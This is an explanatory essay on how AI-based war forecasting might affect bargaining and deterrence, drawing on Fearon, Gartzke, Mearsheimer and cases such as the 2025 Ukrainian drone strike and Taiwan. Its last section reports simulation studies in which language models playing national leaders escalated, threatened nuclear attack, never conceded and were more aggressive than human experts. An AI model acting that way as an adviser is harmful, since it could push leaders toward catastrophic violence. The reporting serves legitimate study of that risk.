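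Some indirect evidence also suggests that transparency helps. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, a blog post from a research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, cites a finding that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to get into disputes with heavy casualties. But these countries also tend to be rich and well armed, which may itself discourage attacks.

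### Why agreement may not be enough

Knowing the odds may not prevent war if attacking first improves a side's chance of winning, because each side then compares any deal with the war it could start. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.35 if B does. After costs of 0.10, striking first is worth 0.65 to A, so A demands at least that much. B would win with probability 0.65 by striking first, which is worth 0.55 after the same costs, so it concedes at most 0.45. No deal satisfies both governments, even though both know every number.

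Fearon compares two states that could gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a duel, and there is no sheriff to enforce a truce. No stable deal exists when striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from the war.

| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Cost of war to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
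|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Better calculation does not help in the fourth case, and it could do harm by revealing a first-strike advantage that neither government had noticed. Making war more expensive does help, as the last row shows.

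Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 thought that attacking first was a great advantage, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more dangerous. In the second row, the range is half as wide as in the first, so half as much disagreement about the odds would be enough to rule out a deal. He also pointed out that new weapons can make wars more decisive without favouring the side that attacks first. If total victory and total defeat both become more likely, cautious governments should find war less attractive.

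A lead that will soon vanish creates a similar problem. One country may have far better drones than a rival that will overtake it within a few years. Both know who would win a war today and who would win one later. The rival would like to prevent an attack by promising not to demand more once it is stronger, but nobody can hold it to that promise. If its expected decline is large compared with what it would lose in a war, the leading country may attack now. It may do so even if it fears only worse terms later, not an attack. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who were more willing to risk war because they expected Russia's army to keep growing. Robert Powell (2006), a political scientist (not the Powell who forecast Ukraine's collapse), argues that the problems created by first-strike advantages and vanishing leads both stem from a large and rapid shift in power.

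A lead in drones can vanish quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*, an opinion article, estimates that a new drone stays useful for only two to six months. A government with such a lead has a reason to attack soon, but it would also have to win the war within those months.

The risk of war also depends on whether rivals can see a shift in power coming. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013), peace prevails when a country's military investments are perfectly visible, because the threat of a preventive war deters it from making them. When a country can arm in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive proof that it is arming. Outsiders can count factories and drones, but they can't easily see how good another country's targeting software is. An arms race in software may therefore be more dangerous than one in tanks, even if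 both sides can calculate accurately what a given weapon would do.

### When the weaker side concedes

A government may avoid a war and still fail to preserve the status quo. Suppose A holds 0.40 of the disputed territory, and both countries learn from a reliable model that A would win a war with probability 0.55. A knows that fighting would bring it 0.45 on average, so it demands more than it has. B knows that it would lose more by fighting than by conceding a little, so it cedes some territory without a war.

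If A's predicted chance of winning had been 0.40 instead, A would have accepted any share above 0.30 and B would have conceded up to 0.50. The existing border lies within that range, so neither side could gain by attacking. A clear forecast makes deterrence stable only if the present division roughly matches the balance of power, so a country that holds more than it could defend benefits from doubt about the outcome.

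*AI prediction services and risks of war* suggests that better forecasting would make wars between great and small powers less likely, but would change little between two great powers, because both would find new ways to hide their strength. The small power might well avoid war by giving in sooner, though, which makes the prediction less hopeful.

Giving in can also invite further demands. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. As Fearon recounts, the Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. If the disputed territory or asset is a source of military strength, handing it over changes each side's chance of winning a later war.

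### Why some wars would remain unpredictable

An attrition model can at best estimate p, the probability that one side wins. The bargaining model also includes each government's costs of fighting, which depend on how much it values what is at stake and how many losses it will accept. Forecasters have estimated these no better than they have estimated breaking points.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.55 and that war would cost A 0.1. B's cost could be anything from zero to 0.2, with every value equally likely, and only B knows it. A demands a share of the prize, and B must accept or fight. If A demands 0.55, B always accepts. If A demands 0.60, B fights whenever its cost is below 0.05, which happens a quarter of the time. A does better on average with the larger demand, getting 0.5625 rather than 0.55, so it takes the risk. One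 dispute in four then ends in war, although both sides calculated the odds of victory correctly. Fearon proved that B can't solve the problem by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

Gartzke (1999) takes this reasoning further in *War Is in the Error Term*. Anything that both sides know in advance, such as a new fleet of drones, changes the terms of the deal but gives them no reason to fight, so war must come from what they can't predict. He compares war to poker. If each player always held the same cards, the others would soon learn them, and nobody with a losing hand would bet.

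If governments settle the disputes whose outcome they can calculate, the wars that happen will tend to be the ones whose outcome was hard to calculate. An attrition model could then be quite good at judging the balance between two countries and still do poorly when tested on past wars. This might explain some failed wartime forecasts, but it isn't a good defense of a model that gets both the losses and the winner wrong.

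Gartzke also doubts that many wars start because one side is losing its lead. If both sides can foresee how a preventive war would end, they should agree on those terms at the start. If they could never trust each other to keep any terms, the war would have to continue until one of them could no longer fight, and that prospect should deter them. The argument is weaker when a government expects to cripple its rival quickly. In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) later reported a mistake in the original article's proof and wrote that correcting it seemed to make large samples less useful for testing such theories.

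Governments also create some of the uncertainty deliberately. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two countries that start with no secrets from each other and choose how much to arm. Each gains by keeping the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If AI made armies easier to assess, governments would have more reason to hide their forces or make their choices less predictable.

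They could try to reveal their strength instead. Lindsey (2015) notes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that leaders and soldiers have often found convincing ways to do so with little sacrifice. But revealing an advantage can destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Japanese knew more about both armies and, according to Fearon, would have preferred a deal. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia might have been able to prevent it.

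Uncertainty may also restrain governments. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who found that states tend to avoid wars whose outcome is uncertain. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose war would lose each side a tenth of what is in dispute. Both know only that A's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.7, and each plans for the worst. A would accept any share above 0.3, and B would concede up to 0.8. If both then learn from a reliable model that the chance is 0.55, the range of deals they would both accept shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.65. They can still reach a deal, but they have much less room for other mistakes.

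### Hopes of a quick victory

John Mearsheimer argues that deterrence depends mostly on the kind of war an attacker expects. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview with a US Air Force journal, Mearsheimer (2018) defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that the expected costs and risks of starting a war outweigh the benefits. His 1983 book of the same title argued that a government that expects a long war of attrition will usually hold back. Wikipedia's article on the book summarises his other main finding, that deterrence mostly fails when a government wrongly believes it can win quickly and at low cost.

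If false hopes of a quick victory cause many wars, a model that exposed them would strengthen deterrence even if it couldn't predict who would eventually win. Russia seems to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022. A forecast of years of attrition, with hundreds of thousands of Russian dead, might have changed the decision to invade if Russia's leaders had believed it.

A would-be attacker could draw opposite lessons from the two recent drone wars, since Azerbaijan won in 44 days and Russia was still fighting in its fifth year. A government that expects a war like Azerbaijan's is much harder to deter than one that expects a war like Russia's, and it will have to judge which comparison fits before the fighting starts.

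Even a government that expects to lose may attack. Mearsheimer cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, when leaders thought their chances were poor but found the political situation intolerable. Fey and Ramsay show in a formal model that wars can start when both sides are pessimistic about winning. A reader commenting on the Stanford blog post adds that a dictator may want a war to suppress opposition at home, whether or not his country wins.

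Before either drone war, Mearsheimer said he did not expect autonomous weapons and AI to make deterrence "more or less likely to work", because deterrence depends on how armies use their weapons. In the same interview, he asked whether a cyberattack could paralyse an army's communications and give the side that struck first a decisive advantage, or whether the victim could always retaliate in kind. He said he didn't know, but whether such weapons weaken or strengthen deterrence depends on the answer.

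### The strike of 1 June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases across Russia with 117 drones, each steered by its own pilot. Russian defences, mainly jamming, stopped about half of them, according to a Euromaidan Press article. The article argues that autonomous drones would not have needed a radio link, and that Ukraine could therefore have sent a thousand. It predicts that in five years surprise attacks on conventional targets will be "terrifyingly easy" to launch.

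If half had got through, 500 of a thousand drones would have reached their targets instead of about 58. This estimate is crude because autonomous drones avoid jamming but not guns, nets or shelters. Mearsheimer had said that surprise was becoming harder because countries were better at spying on each other's communications. The strike shows that surprise was still possible, even against a country that had been at war for more than three years.

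But a surprise attack can succeed without giving a large first-strike advantage, which in the bargaining model depends on how much the attack improves the attacker's chance of winning the war. Firing first decided the missile battle between identical forces because each side could hit everything the other had. The attack on the Russian airfields didn't reach most of Russia's army, and the war was still going on 18 months later. The same attack would matter more in a war that depended mainly on aircraft.

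Ukraine also faced the same problem as Japan before 1904. If it had threatened Russia with the attack to get better terms, Russia could have moved or protected its aircraft. An enemy's calculations therefore omit capabilities that depend on surprise, however good its models are.

*AI prediction services and risks of war* offers a more hopeful forecast, in which AI prediction favours defenders for five to fifteen years. Early warning and better planning would make surprise attacks less likely to succeed, and defenders could act randomly to make their moves harder to predict. The author admits the view may be biased, because governments advertise defensive uses of AI and hide offensive ones.

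### The Taiwan Strait

China wants to bring Taiwan under its control, and the United States would probably try to prevent this by force. Mearsheimer thinks China would be hard to deter in a crisis, because it is deeply committed to ending Taiwan's independence and would keep looking for a way to do it.

The bargaining model shows why commitment matters. Beijing holds none of the disputed island, so attacking is worthwhile whenever its chance of winning is greater than its losses from the war, measured as a share of what Taiwan is worth to it. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of winning is 0.3 and its losses would be 0.4 of Taiwan's value, so it should not attack. If it comes to value Taiwan twice as highly, the same losses amount to only 0.2, and attacking becomes worthwhile. No attrition model could show that change, because the military balance is the same.

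A model also could not calculate whether the United States would defend Taiwan. If China had a 0.8 chance of winning against Taiwan alone and a 0.3 chance against both, and the chance of American intervention were 0.5, China's overall chance of winning would be 0.55. Better models of combat could improve the estimates of China's chances in each case, but not the estimate of whether the United States would intervene.

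Optimists can reasonably argue that a clear forecast would help deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China's own models showed that drones and missiles would sink much of its invasion fleet, its leaders would have no reason to hope for a quick victory. A clear forecast of Chinese success would instead encourage an invasion, and might lead Taiwan to concede without a fight.

Pessimists can cite Mearsheimer's view that deterrence between China and the United States depends largely on air and naval forces. Ships and airfields are large targets that one salvo can disable, so striking first may bring a greater advantage against them than against infantry scattered along a front. China's models also remain untested in a major war, so its leaders could be confident and wrong.

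### AI advice in a crisis

Governments might also use AI to decide what to do once a crisis has begun. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, and then both chose their own at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Stronger models have since been released.

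The results depended heavily on whether the crisis had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious when it had plenty of time, but escalated sharply when it was about to lose. Its opponents had seen its restraint and expected it to continue. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Its past behaviour was a poor guide once the situation changed, as an attrition coefficient from the last round of fighting can be. Payne acknowledges that games with deadlines also had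 different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference in behaviour.

In the bargaining model, concessions keep the peace. The AI models in these games never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. After nuclear threats or attacks, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The rules may be partly responsible, since every game produced a winner and none rewarded a fair settlement.

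Some of Payne's other conclusions have less support. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before an opportunity closed, but the scenario given to at least one of them included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also concludes that conflict came faster when both sides believed each other's threats. This rests on games in which models played copies of themselves. Both sides had high credibility in two of those games, which lasted 7 and 40 turns.

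*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts. It gave both groups the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026, and randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. These results are a reason for caution about AI advisers, but the models tested are now more than two years old.

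The effect on deterrence depends largely on whether people accept the AI's advice. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study which found that trust in military AI varies with the person, how much seems to be at stake and the information on the screen. According to one reader's summary of the experiments, people generally trusted AI more in targeting decisions when they could see more of the data behind its recommendations. This is sensible if the data are good, but a detailed display could also make a poor forecast more convincing.

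*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* discusses errors of judgement that could undermine nuclear deterrence, including overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go faster and better than they usually do) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because it seems coherent). An AI forecast could correct or reinforce these errors. If each government builds its own model from its own data, one model may put A's chance of winning at 70 per cent and the other at 40 per cent, as in the example with no possible deal. Without the models, both governments might have admitted that they didn't know who would win.

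*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decisions, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. A government that must respond within minutes has little time to check the forecast or look for a deal.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more reassuring. It predicts that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals will have little effect on how they judge the risk of escalation, but a large effect on which targets they choose. An army will want to disable its enemy's algorithms, but if it goes too far, the enemy may be unable to see what is happening and may fear the worst. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to launch nuclear weapons quickly and automatically. A strike that blinded a country with such a system could set off the escalation the attacker was trying to avoid.
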